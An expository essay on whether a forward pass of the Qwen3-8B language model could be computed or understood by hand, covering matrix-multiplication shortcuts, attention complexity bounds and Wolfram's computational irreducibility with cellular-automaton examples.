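A person who finished a forward pass by hand might still have learned nothing about the goal of the network's calculation or the algorithm it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a machine that processes information: the goal of the calculation, the algorithm, and the way physical parts carry it out. They place a neural network's multiplications by weights at the third level, about which researchers already know essentially everything. Stepping through the forward pass by hand would repeat work at that level.

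Scientists usually know more about why a simulation produces a result than they know about a language model's output. Beisbart gives the example of a climate model that predicted a rise in sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Researchers can at least outline why the model produced that figure, because they chose the equations for the air and the oceans, though they would find it extremely hard to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. They can't give even an outline for a language model, because training set its weights and nobody chose equations for grammar or geography.

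Stepping through is still useful for some purposes. A defence attorney who wants to know whether a computer calculated her client's score correctly needs only the right answer, which a careful clerk could work out by hand. If she wants to know why the score is high, or whether a different address would have lowered it, the completed calculation isn't enough.

Lillicrap and Kording leave open three possibilities: people may eventually achieve such understanding, only some future intelligence greater than a human one could, or nobody can. The three senses of "cannot" therefore apply to understanding a network as well as to running it. Turing's clerk shows that a procedure exists for running a network, but no comparable argument settles whether anyone could understand one.

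### Fewer steps or fewer bits

The obstacle to obtaining Qwen3-8B's output by hand would be one of principle if no procedure could produce that output in far fewer steps. The number of steps in one method doesn't settle this. Nobody could add the same number a trillion times by hand, but anyone can get the result with one multiplication. If Qwen3-8B's output had a similar shortcut, the 10,500 working years would be only the time that one method takes.

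A barrier to knowing the whole model would require that nobody could describe the network in far fewer bits. If a much shorter description existed, a person might learn it, carry it in their head and pass the theory test. The description would also have to be one that people could use, because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a compressed computer file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

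The number of steps and the length of the description can vary independently.

| | Quick answer | No known quick answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | Adding the same number a trillion times | SHA-256 |
| **Long description** | A table of a million random numbers | A million-round hash function that mixes in the next number from the table in each round |

The instructions for SHA-256, the hash function that Shirriff worked on by hand, fit on a few pages, and a person could learn them. But nobody knows how to get the result for a new input without running most of the rounds, even though Bitcoin miners would profit greatly from such a shortcut. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, so even here the barrier is only a well-supported conjecture.

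A table of random numbers is the opposite case, too long to memorise but very easy to use. A million ten-digit numbers chosen at random take about 33 million bits to write down, and because they follow no pattern, there is no shorter way to describe them. But someone who wants entry 734,512 can turn to the right line and read it.

Storing answers can also replace calculation. In principle, a table could list Qwen3-8B's next token for every possible ten-token prompt, and a person could then look up any answer in one step. The table would have more than 10⁵¹ entries, far too many to print. The network's 131 billion bits of weights are an enormously compressed description of that table, but computing each entry from them takes billions of multiply-adds. A quick way to get an answer helps a person only if the description it requires is also a manageable size.

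In its published form, Qwen3-8B most resembles the hash function with the long table, because it has a long list of numbers and uses nearly all of them for every token. Another form might produce the same outputs in fewer steps, have a shorter description, or both.

At 10 seconds per multiply-add, a person could finish a token in one working year if a shortcut reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 10,500, or in a 40-year career if it reduced them by a factor of 263. Learning the model is a separate task. At 10 bits a second, a person could take in about 72 million bits in a working year, so learning the model in that time would require a description about 1,800 times shorter than the published weights.

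## Can the same output be computed exactly in far fewer steps?

The weights of Qwen3-8B stay the same after training, so a person could study them for as long as they liked before receiving the first question. This preparation might reduce the work needed to compute each token.

In the first layer, the query, key and value depend only on the token's embedding, and the embedding table has just 151,936 rows. Somebody could calculate the three lists for every row in advance and print them in a book of about 470,000 pages. The person would then copy the token's lists and adjust them for its position. This saves 25.2 million multiply-adds, or 35 of the 10,500 working years, without changing the output. After the first layer's attention stage, the numbers also depend on the rest of the text, and there are far too many possible cases to print.

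Everywhere else, the person needs a faster way to multiply a known matrix by a new list of numbers. The matrix is a table of weights with one row for each unit.

### Most matrices have no short program

A counting argument limits how much preparation can help. A product with *n* = 4,096 inputs and *n* units, such as the query product, has *n*² weights. If each weight is one of 256 values, it takes 8 bits to specify. The whole matrix then takes 8*n*² bits, or about 134 million, so there are 2^(8*n*²) possible matrices.

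Any preparation produces a program, which is a fixed list of steps. Each step combines two numbers that the person already has, for instance by multiplying one by a constant and adding the product to the other. Picking one number out of 16.8 million takes 24 bits, and choosing among 65,536 kinds of step takes 16 bits. Writing down one step therefore takes 24 + 24 + 16 = 64 bits, so there are at most 2^(64*s*) programs with *s* steps.

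No program can be correct for two different matrices. If the matrices differ in some column, an input with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else gives two different results. To have a program for every matrix, one therefore needs

2^(64*s*) ≥ 2^(8*n*²), so *s* ≥ *n*²/8 = 2,097,152.

The direct method takes 16.8 million steps, so no preparation can guarantee more than an eightfold reduction for every such matrix. Larger reductions are also rare, since programs with two million steps work for fewer than one matrix in 10^1,800,000. For larger matrices, identifying an earlier result takes more bits, roughly in proportion to log *n*, so the lower bound on the number of steps grows as *n*²/log *n*.

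If every product in Qwen3-8B took an eighth of the steps, computing one token by hand would still take about 1,300 working years. Because the published weights have 16 bits each, the steps can be cut by only a factor of four by the same count, which leaves 2,600 years.

These figures are illustrative. The argument assumes arithmetic with a limited set of numbers, where a sum that passes the largest value wraps around to the smallest, like the hours on a clock. It also concerns typical matrices. Training doesn't pick matrices at random, so a trained matrix could be one of the rare exceptions with a short program.

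Proving that a particular matrix is not an exception would be very hard. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that people can prove very little about unrestricted programs of this kind. Nobody has shown, for even one specific problem whose solutions are easy to check, that the number of steps needed to solve it must grow faster than the length of the input.

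### Sums and tables prepared in advance

In 1974, John Savage published a method that comes within a constant factor of the counting bound. The method is easiest to follow if every weight is 0 or 1, so that each unit's total is the sum of some of the 4,096 activations. The person splits the activations into groups of nine and works out the sum of every possible selection from each group. Each group has 512 selections, and each new sum takes one addition to an earlier one. A unit's total then takes one addition per group, and the whole product takes about 2.1 million additions.

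Weights with eight binary digits require eight rounds, one for each digit, although all the rounds can use the same sums. With groups of 12, the product takes 12.6 million additions, a quarter fewer than the direct method. With 11 digits, the saving disappears. The weights of Qwen3-8B vary so much in size that writing them all to the same number of places takes more than 11 digits, so the method doesn't shorten the query product.

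Savage's method requires no preparation. In 2007 Williams showed, in *Matrix-Vector Multiplication in Sub-Quadratic Time (Some Preprocessing Required)*, that preparing tables in advance can save more steps. If the weights and the activations both come from a set of *K* values, preparing the tables takes about *n*^(2 + *ε* log₂ *K*) steps, and each exact product then takes about *n*²/(*ε* log *n*)² steps. A larger *ε* means larger tables and less work per product.

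The tables grow very quickly with *K*. Suppose activations, too, have only 256 possible values. Two neighbouring activations then have 65,536 possible combinations, and a table can list what each combination adds to all 4,096 totals. The person looks up one list for each of the 2,048 pairs and adds up the lists, which takes 8.4 million additions, half the work of the direct method. For the query product of a single layer, these tables would fill 275 million pages, or about 13 kilometres of shelf. Grouping the activations in threes would reduce the work to a third of the direct method's, but the tables would be about 170 times as long.

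Williams reduces the number of steps by a further factor by tallying. The person counts how often each possible result from the tables appears and multiplies each result by its count at the end, instead of adding results one by one. This saves steps only if results recur often. If the person handles two units at a time, there are 65,536 possible pairs of results and only 2,048 lookups, so hardly any pair would come up twice.

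The counting bound doesn't apply directly to methods with large tables, because a table can hold far more information than a short list of steps. But Anand, van den Brand and McCarty (2025), in *The Structural Complexity of Matrix-Vector Multiplication*, cite a proof by Grønlund and Larsen that methods with tables of any practical size have much the same limit. They still need on the order of *n*²/log *n* steps per product when the entries can take enough different values. Winograd proved in 1970 that if the entries can take infinitely many values and no preparation is allowed, the number of operations must in general grow as *n*².

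Better results exist for yes/no matrices, whose entries are 0 or 1. Their product only records whether a row and the input both have a 1 in the same place. *Faster Online Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2016) reduces the average time for such a product by a factor that grows faster than any power of log *n*, but more slowly than any power of *n*. Doing much better is impossible if a widely used assumption, the online matrix-vector (OMv) conjecture, is true. In the OMv problem, a method can process a yes/no matrix in advance, but it then receives *n* inputs one at a time and must answer each before receiving the next. The conjecture states that no method cuts the total time from *n*³ to *n*^(3 − *ε*), for any fixed *ε* above zero. *Partially Dynamic Algorithms for Single-Source Temporal Paths* (November 2026) still relied on it.

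A person generating text is in the same position, because the next token's activations depend on the token just chosen. When many inputs are available at once, as with a long prompt, faster methods exist. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and a person can apply his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, this would cut the work of the query product by slightly more than half, if an addition takes a person as long as a multiply-add. OpenAI has since published a paper by one of its models on the limits of such methods. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*, the paper's result is that the number of operations for two *n* × *n* matrices grows at best as *n*^(9/4), compared with *n*³ for the ordinary method. OpenAI's version of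 the proof for the proof checker Lean covers methods that don't use division, such as Strassen's, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026).

None of this helps with a single token. Williams explains that Strassen's method and its successors save work because each row and column is used in many different pairs. With only one input, each row is used once, so he thought such methods were unlikely to help, though he had not ruled it out.

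### Matrices with repeated patterns

If a trained matrix is an exception to the counting bound, it must have structure that a person could use. Suppose two units have the same weights except in ten places. Once the person has the first unit's total, they can get the second by correcting for those ten weights instead of doing 4,096 multiply-adds. If many rows are similar, the person can compute each row's total from that of a similar row, correcting only for the weights that differ.

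Anand and colleagues prove how much this saves for matrices of zeros and ones. They measure structure by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of columns in which the rows contain every possible pattern of zeros and ones. A matrix with a low VC dimension *d* has many similar rows. After preparation that takes about *n*² steps, each product takes about *n*^(2 − 1/*d*) steps. The results are exact, and the method tolerates a limited number of entries that break the pattern. They offer this as a reason similar methods work well in practice on data such as networks of links, although the problem is provably hard for random matrices.

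For *n* = 4,096 and *d* = 2, the formula gives 262,144 steps, 64 times fewer than the direct method, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If every product in Qwen3-8B allowed this saving, computing one token by hand would take 164 working years, or about four careers.

But the weights of Qwen3-8B aren't zeros and ones. Anand and colleagues extend the method to other numbers, using a similar measure in place of the VC dimension, but the time grows in proportion to the number of different values in a column. With 256 values and *d* = 2, the formula gives 67 million steps, four times as many as the direct method. This is because, if each weight were equally likely to have any of 256 values, two units would agree in only about 16 of their 4,096 weights, and the person would have to correct the rest.

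Stronger structure allows even faster products. *Fast and simple multiplication of bounded twin-width matrices* (2026) gives a method that takes time roughly proportional to *n* for matrices that can be shrunk step by step by merging similar rows or columns, with few mismatches along the way. A trained weight matrix has no obvious reason to have this structure. Its weights may well be close to a simpler pattern, but replacing them with that pattern would only approximate the output.

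### Skipping units that output zero

Besides preparing in advance, a person can save steps by skipping multiplications that turn out to be unnecessary for a particular input. In the toy network, the second hidden unit's activation was 0, so the person could have skipped the weight that multiplies it. ReLU produces a zero whenever a sum is negative, and skipping multiplications by zero never changes the output. Mixture-of-experts models skip weights by design, but here the person discovers which ones to skip during the calculation.

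Qwen3-8B uses a smooth function instead of ReLU. The function's value is close to 0 for strongly negative sums but almost never exactly 0, so a person who skipped those units would get only an approximate result.

Even if Qwen3-8B used ReLU, a person could skip at most two thirds of the feed-forward work. They would have to calculate the first set of 12,288 feed-forward units in full to find out which are zero. Only then could they skip the matching units in the second set and the matching inputs to the third. Attention and the final scores would take as long as before, and the token would still require 3.9 billion multiply-adds even if nearly all the activations were zero.

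Some engineers train a small extra network to guess which units will be inactive, so that a computer can skip the first set as well. A wrong guess changes the output. Even if the guesses were always right and required no work, a person would need about 3,000 working years per token to compute the rest of the model.

The table compares the savings for one token, on the assumption that a saving on the query product holds for the whole model.

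| Method | Work left | Exact for Qwen3-8B as published? | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 100% | Yes | 10,500 |
| Sums of groups of 12 activations | 75% | No, weights must have eight digits | 7,900 |
| Skipping zeros, at best | 52% | No, the model must use ReLU | 5,500 |
| Printed tables for pairs of activations | 50% | No, weights and activations must have 256 values | 5,300 |
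| Counting bound for 256 values | 12.5% | Not a method, only a limit | 1,300 |

Each of the three shortcuts is exact, apart from tiny rounding differences, for a model that meets its condition. Changing Qwen3-8B to meet one of these conditions would produce a different model.

### Attention over long texts

At the limit of 131,072 tokens, attention takes five times as much work as the calculations that use the weights. Attention compares on the order of *n*² pairs of tokens in a text of *n* tokens, and one might hope to find the important pairs without checking them all.

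Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that whether attention can be computed in far fewer steps depends on how large the numbers in the queries and keys are. If they stay well below √log *n*, the scores are so similar that simple polynomials can replace the exponentials in softmax, and a person can compute attention very precisely in a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*. If they reach about √log *n*, softmax can give almost all the weight to a few keys, and the person has to find those keys. As *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) explains, Alman and Song proved that no method can then reach very high precision in *n*^(2 − *ε*) steps unless an assumption called SETH is false. Reproducing a model's output exactly requires such precision.

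The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns logical formulas made of clauses of limited length. One can check whether any choice of true and false for a formula's *n* variables satisfies it by trying all 2^*n* combinations. SETH is the conjecture that, as the length limit rises, the number of steps the best possible method needs grows at a rate arbitrarily close to 2^*n*.

SETH is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (MIT Hardness Group, Brunner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that count the satisfying combinations in 2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)) steps for any fixed clause length. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, which SETH rules out.

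The lower bound for attention can hold even if SETH is false, because the proof uses another problem, Orthogonal Vectors. That problem is to decide, given two lists of *n* rows of zeros and ones, whether some row from the first list and some row from the second never have a 1 in the same place. One can turn the rows into queries and keys so that a fast and precise method for computing attention would reveal such a pair. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) points out that the bound therefore holds if Orthogonal Vectors is hard.

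SETH had been the main reason to believe that Orthogonal Vectors takes nearly *n*² steps. Chukhin reports that the new algorithms are not known to solve it any faster, and that the best known method is still only slightly faster than comparing all the pairs. He also proves, without any assumption, that a restricted kind of circuit needs nearly *n*² operations when the rows are long enough. The question is still open for unrestricted methods, so the lower bound for attention now depends on a conjecture that has less support than it had in September 2026.

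Some methods avoid comparing every pair, but they work best when queries and keys are very short. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) gives one that takes about *n*^(2 − 1/*d*) steps when each query and key has *d* numbers. Huang and Chen reduce this to about *n*^(2 − 2/(*k* + 1)), where *k* is half of *d*, rounded down. When *d* is two or three, the time is nearly proportional to *n*. Each query piece in Qwen3-8B has 128 numbers, so the exponent is 1.97. With 131,072 tokens, that would reduce the number of steps by a factor of 1.4 at most, before counting the factors the formula omits, which can be very large when *d* is 128.

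### Two assumptions that fell in October 2026

An assumption about how hard a problem is can also prove false without making the work noticeably shorter. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. For decades the best methods took roughly *n*² and *n*³ steps, and researchers based many other results on the assumption that no method could lower these exponents.

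Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent reduces the number of steps by about 1%, and halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. These figures ignore the constant factors in the new algorithms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". With those factors included, the old method is faster for any list a person could write down.

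The same algorithm refuted some variants of the OMv conjecture in which the person gets a hint about the next input, but only for hints of a certain shape. One lower bound for attention with keys and values that change over time had relied partly on those variants. The refutation removed some of the support for thinking that such attention must be slow, but it did not provide a faster way to compute it.

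## Is a forward pass computationally irreducible?

Even with the known ways of saving steps, a person would need thousands of working years per token. This may be because no large saving exists. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has argued since the 1980s that for many processes, nobody can find the outcome much faster than by running them. He calls this property computational irreducibility. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a simple rule.

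### Two rules that differ in one entry

In the simplest cellular automata, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives a result for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading each rule's eight results as a binary number.

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
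|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 158 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rules 158 and 30 differ only when all three cells are black. From a single black cell, they produce these rows.

| Row | Rule 158 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 11101 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1110011 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 111011101 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 11100110011 | 11011110111 |

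*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) describes the pattern in Rule 158. Even rows repeat the block 1110 and end with a single 1, while odd rows begin with 111 and then repeat 0011. A person can therefore write down row 1,000 without working out the earlier rows, because it is 500 copies of 1110 followed by a 1. Rule 30 has no visible pattern of this kind, and *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) reported that nobody knew a shortcut to an arbitrary cell. Rows 1 to 1,000 contain just over a million cells, so at 10 seconds per cell, a person would take about 1.4 working years to reach row 1,000.

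Some cellular automaton rules have a shortcut that works from any starting row. Rule 90 makes a cell black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black on the previous step. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black when exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start. A person can therefore work out the cell's colour from those two cells without computing the 1,023 rows in between.

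Wolfram conjectures that Rule 30 has no comparable shortcut, and that the same is true of most systems with complex behaviour. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science* gives his reason. Predicting a system is itself a computation, and his hypothesis is that this computation can't be more sophisticated than the system's own. If so, the predictor has no general way to reach the result sooner than the system does.

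### A formal definition

Taken literally, irreducibility means that the only way to find row *n* is to compute every earlier row. Zwirn and Delahaye thought this definition too strict, because someone could swap black and white in every row, adapt the rule to match, and swap the colours back at the end. They would reach row *n* without computing the original rows in between, but they would save no work.

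Zwirn and Delahaye's proposed definition allows for such detours. Let *T*(*n*) be the time that the best row-by-row program takes to reach row *n*. Another program approximates the row-by-row program if, on the way to row *n*, it produces a series of intermediate results that a fixed second program can convert into rows 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each conversion must take much less than *T*(*n*)/*n*, the average time for one row. An automaton is irreducible if every program that can compute all its rows approximates the row-by-row program in this way.

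Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if an automaton is irreducible, no program can find row *n* faster than the best row-by-row program, apart from a constant factor. Call the best row-by-row program's running time *T*(*n*). Because the automaton is irreducible, the intermediate results of any program that finds row *n* can be converted into the automaton's rows, and each conversion takes much less than *T*(*n*)/*n*. Adding all *n* conversions to the program therefore adds much less than *T*(*n*) to its running time. The expanded program writes every row in turn, so it takes about *T*(*n*) or longer. Since the conversions account for very little of that time, the original program must also take about *T*(*n*) or longer.

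*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) counts a sequence as irreducible even if only some of its terms are hard to compute. For example, every even term might be 1 while the odd terms are irreducible. The paper reserves "strongly irreducible" for sequences with no such easy terms.

A constant-factor speedup matters more to a person calculating by hand than to the theory. Under any of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, four neighbouring cells after four steps depend on only 12 cells in the starting row. A printed table of all 2¹² = 4,096 cases would let one lookup replace 16 single-cell updates. Using eight cells and eight steps would save a factor of 64, with a table of 16.8 million entries. Rule 30 could be formally irreducible and still allow these savings. For Qwen3-8B, a 263-fold speedup would let a person compute one token in a 40-year career,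 and a proof of irreducibility wouldn't rule out a speedup of that size.

### What mathematicians have proved about Rule 110

Zwirn and Delahaye left it as an open problem to prove that any particular automaton or function is irreducible. They listed candidates, including Rules 30 and 110, the *n*th prime number, and 2ⁿ written in decimal. Two years later Zwirn pointed out that 3²ⁿ = 3ⁿ × 3ⁿ, so a person calculating powers of 3 can skip most of the earlier ones. The same shortcut works for the last candidate, powers of 2, where ten squarings are enough to get from 2 to 2¹⁰²⁴. Zwirn suggested two new candidates, again without proof.

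The strongest results are about Rule 110, which produces small structures that move and collide against a regular background. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that, given a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computer's calculation. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, then showed that it can do this with only polynomially more steps than the machine it imitates, whereas earlier constructions had needed exponentially more. Predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete.

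P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A crowd working in parallel could solve some of these problems in very few rounds, a number that grows only as a power of log *t*. These problems form the class NC, which includes multiplication and the prediction of Rule 90. Every problem in P can be converted into any P-complete problem. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* explains that a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore provide one for all of P, making P and NC the same class. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they do, no crowd can predict Rule 110 in so few rounds, because predicting it is P-complete.

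This is much weaker than irreducibility. It concerns arbitrary starting rows, so some rows may still be easy, and it limits how far a crowd can reduce the number of rounds, not how far one person can reduce their total work. It also leaves room for large savings. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* studies automata that imitate a flowing gas. Even assuming a further conjecture, it rules out only methods whose number of rounds grows more slowly than about √*t*, where *t* is the number of steps. For a million steps, √*t* is 1,000.

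Predicting an automaton can also be P-complete even when most of its steps are unnecessary. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs automata that take *n*² steps to imitate *n* steps of another machine. If the starting row properly encodes that machine, a person could run the machine for 1,000 steps instead of running the automaton for a million. Universality alone is even weaker evidence of irreducibility. Under a standard assumption, *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) gives examples of automata that can carry out any computation, but only inefficiently.

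Recent machine learning papers sometimes claim more than these theorems prove. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from the universality of Rule 110 that finding a distant cell's state requires simulating every step "without shortcuts". That is Wolfram's conjecture, and neither universality nor P-completeness proves it. In *P completeness*, a note to his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram strongly suspected that predicting Rules 30 and 110 lies outside NC, but wrote that there was no known way to establish it. The later theorem by Neary and Woods does not cover Rule 30.

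### A calculation that stops after 36 layers

The formal definition of computational irreducibility compares how two running times grow as *n* increases, but a forward pass has no *n*. Qwen3-8B stops after 36 layers, and each layer has its own weights, so the model doesn't apply the same rule repeatedly.

Computational irreducibility, as Zwirn and Delahaye define it, does not apply to one forward pass. They explicitly exclude finite calculations, because the fastest program for a single known result just prints it. The same reasoning applies to any finite set of prompts, because in the formal theory, a table of Qwen3-8B's answers would count as a shortcut even if it were too long to print.

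Zenil and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a process is irreducible if nobody knows a shortcut. They note that this definition can apply to a computation with a single fixed input, whereas ordinary measures of complexity describe how running time grows with the length of the input. A forward pass of Qwen3-8B is currently irreducible by this standard, because the known methods for reducing the published model's computation without changing its output save very little. But it would no longer count as irreducible if somebody found a better method, so this definition can't show that a shortcut is impossible in principle.

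A slow computation can have an easily predictable result. Zenil and colleagues ran nearly three million very small Turing machines on 21 inputs each and stopped any that were still running after 1,000 steps. A program then tried to fill in the missing results from the pattern of the others. In one example, the results were 3, 6, 9 and 12, then a gap, then 18 and 21, and the program filled the gap with 15. Because a pattern might not hold, Zenil and colleagues ran some machines for longer to check the guesses.

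### Growing networks and long texts

One could apply the formal definition to a family of networks with more and more layers. For inputs of 0 or 1, a ReLU unit with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A unit with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Copies of these two units can be combined into any logical circuit, including one that carries out a step of Rule 30. A family of networks that ran more and more steps of Rule 30 would be as hard to shorten as Rule 30 itself.

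Wolfram notes that working out the output of an arbitrary logical circuit is P-complete. Therefore, if P and NC differ and network depth is unlimited, no crowd can evaluate every possible network in very few rounds. But this concerns networks that somebody could build, whereas training sets a language model's weights to predict text. The argument does not show that a trained model contains anything like Rule 30.

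A general method for evaluating networks would also have to read the weights of each new network. A forward pass does only about one multiply-add per weight, so no such method could be more than a constant factor faster than a forward pass. This limit doesn't apply to a person who spends years studying one network in advance.

Irreducibility is more plausible for the generation of a long text than for a single forward pass. Each token a language model produces becomes part of its next input, so the model applies the same procedure repeatedly, as an automaton does. If the software always picks the token with the highest score, the prompt determines the whole text. The question is then whether anyone could find the *n*th token without first finding something equivalent to the *n* − 1 tokens before it.

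Even this version of the claim has to be about an idealised model with no limit on the length of text it can handle. Qwen3-8B can handle at most 131,072 tokens. If the software dropped the oldest token whenever it added a new one, there would be about 10^679,000 possible texts of that length. One of them would eventually recur, and from then on the output would repeat for ever. A text that repeats is formally reducible, however late the repetition begins.

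The answer would also depend on the prompt. If someone asks for the word "yes" over and over, the thousandth word is obvious. If someone asks for the rows of Rule 30 and the model makes no mistakes, finding a distant token is as hard as finding a distant cell. An ordinary request for a story is probably closer to the second case, since a small change early on can alter everything after it. That is a guess, and proving it would be harder than proving that Rule 30 is irreducible, which no one has yet done.

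If the text were computationally irreducible, a person who wanted the hundredth token would have to work through the 99 before it, or do something equivalent. Each token might still take fewer than 7.57 billion multiply-adds.

### Wolfram's account of machine learning

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), Wolfram used irreducibility to explain what training produces. He replaced neural networks with simpler systems that he could draw in full. One of these, the rule array, is a grid of cells like the history of a cellular automaton, except that each cell at each step can follow either of two rules. The choice of rule at each place corresponds to a weight. To train the array, a program repeatedly changes one choice at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

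This crude method works surprisingly well. In one task, the pattern that grows from a single black cell had to die out after exactly 30 steps. The program achieved this after trying 1,705 changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array. In another task, 50,000 changes produced an array that came close to computing a function with several sudden jumps.

Different training runs reach the same goal with different arrays. Most of these look disorderly, and Wolfram could see no mechanism in them. When the pattern had to last 50 steps, however, he could build a simple solution by putting the second rule at a single well-chosen place. Training normally missed this solution. For logical functions, he could also build arrays from a formula and follow how they worked, but they were considerably larger than the ones training found.

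Wolfram concludes that training picks out pieces of irreducible computation that happen to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism. This is like building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the wall's pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were there. If he is right, people can trace every step of a network, but they shouldn't expect a "global human-level explanation" of what it does. He also thinks networks would probably lose much of their ability if training were restricted to understandable solutions.

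The experiments show that training can find disorderly solutions when tidy ones exist, but not that the disorderly ones are irreducible. Wolfram only expects that they are, and an array that runs for 30 or 50 steps is a finite calculation, like a forward pass. A disorderly appearance is weak evidence of irreducibility. Zwirn describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who rewrote a game with reducible rules in an equivalent form that seemed irreducible. A messy array might likewise look orderly in a different notation.

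The argument doesn't carry over directly to language models, because they are trained differently. Developers calculate how to adjust all the weights slightly at once, and random changes play a much smaller part. Wolfram also tried always making the single change that helped most. This method got stuck on the function with jumps, but starting from a uniform array, it found what he calls a very "mechanical" solution to the task of dying out after a set number of steps. How disordered a solution is therefore depends on the task and the training method, and we can't tell from his small models which of these cases a language model resembles.

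A process with no shortcut can still have an explanation. Someone who knows long division can explain why every step works without being able to guess the digits of the answer. Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that the lack of a shortcut rules out an explanation, because they take understanding a process to mean predicting its outcome or at least anticipating it.

Wolfram thinks that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that people can predict with little effort. Physicists, for example, can describe a gas without following its molecules. Wolfram doubts whether the pockets in a neural network will include anything people want to know about it.

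### Predictable blocks in an unpredictable row

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld had already developed a systematic way to look for such pockets in cellular automata in their 2004 paper *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They used coarse-graining, which replaces many small parts of a system with fewer large ones. They divided the row into groups of *N* cells and represented each group by one large cell, whose colour depended on the pattern inside. They then looked for a rule for the large cells that would give the same result whether one ran the original automaton for *N* steps and then grouped the cells, or grouped the cells first and ran the new rule for one step.

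The main example is Rule 146, which produces rows that look random. It makes a cell black only if that cell and its two neighbours were 111, 100 or 001 in the row before, where 1 is black and 0 is white. Suppose each large cell stands for three small ones and is black only if all three are black. Under Rule 146, three neighbouring black cells can arise only from five neighbouring black cells in the row before, because any other combination would require the same cell to be both black and white. Those five must have come from seven, and the seven from nine. A large cell is therefore black after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were black at the start.

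This is Rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256 rules. Under Rule 128, a solid black block loses one cell at each end in every step. If a block of 3,000 black cells has white cells beyond both ends and lines up with the groups of three, it is 1,000 large cells long, and after 400 large steps it is 200 large cells long. A person can thus calculate that, after 1,200 steps of Rule 146, 600 of the original 3,000 cells will still form a solid block, without working out the random-looking pattern around it.

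Zenil and colleagues questioned whether such predictions could hold for every starting row and any number of steps. The predictions for Rule 146 do, because the new rule is correct for all 512 possible patterns of nine cells.

The discarded details still affect one another. Changing one cell inside a large white cell can alter a widening area of Rule 146's later rows, but the large cells keep the same colours. Israeli and Goldenfeld also construct a case where the two levels are easy to separate. Every cell has both a letter and a digit, and the letters follow Rule 110 while the digits follow Rule 128. The whole system is as hard to predict as Rule 110, but anyone who wants to predict only the digits can ignore the letters.

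Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110. They called Rule 110 irreducible because it is universal, a looser criterion than the one Zwirn and Delahaye later proposed. Under Rule 110, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. So if each large cell stands for five cells and is black only for 01010, all the large cells turn white after one large step and stay white. This prediction is correct but nearly useless, and Israeli and Goldenfeld conceded in their longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, that one might call it trivial.

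That paper gives a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Albert and Culik, who left some entries in its rule unspecified. If we fill these in so that a cell keeps its colour, grouping pairs of cells into larger cells gives a four-colour automaton that never changes. The larger cells show three kinds of lasting structure and leave out the complicated activity around them.

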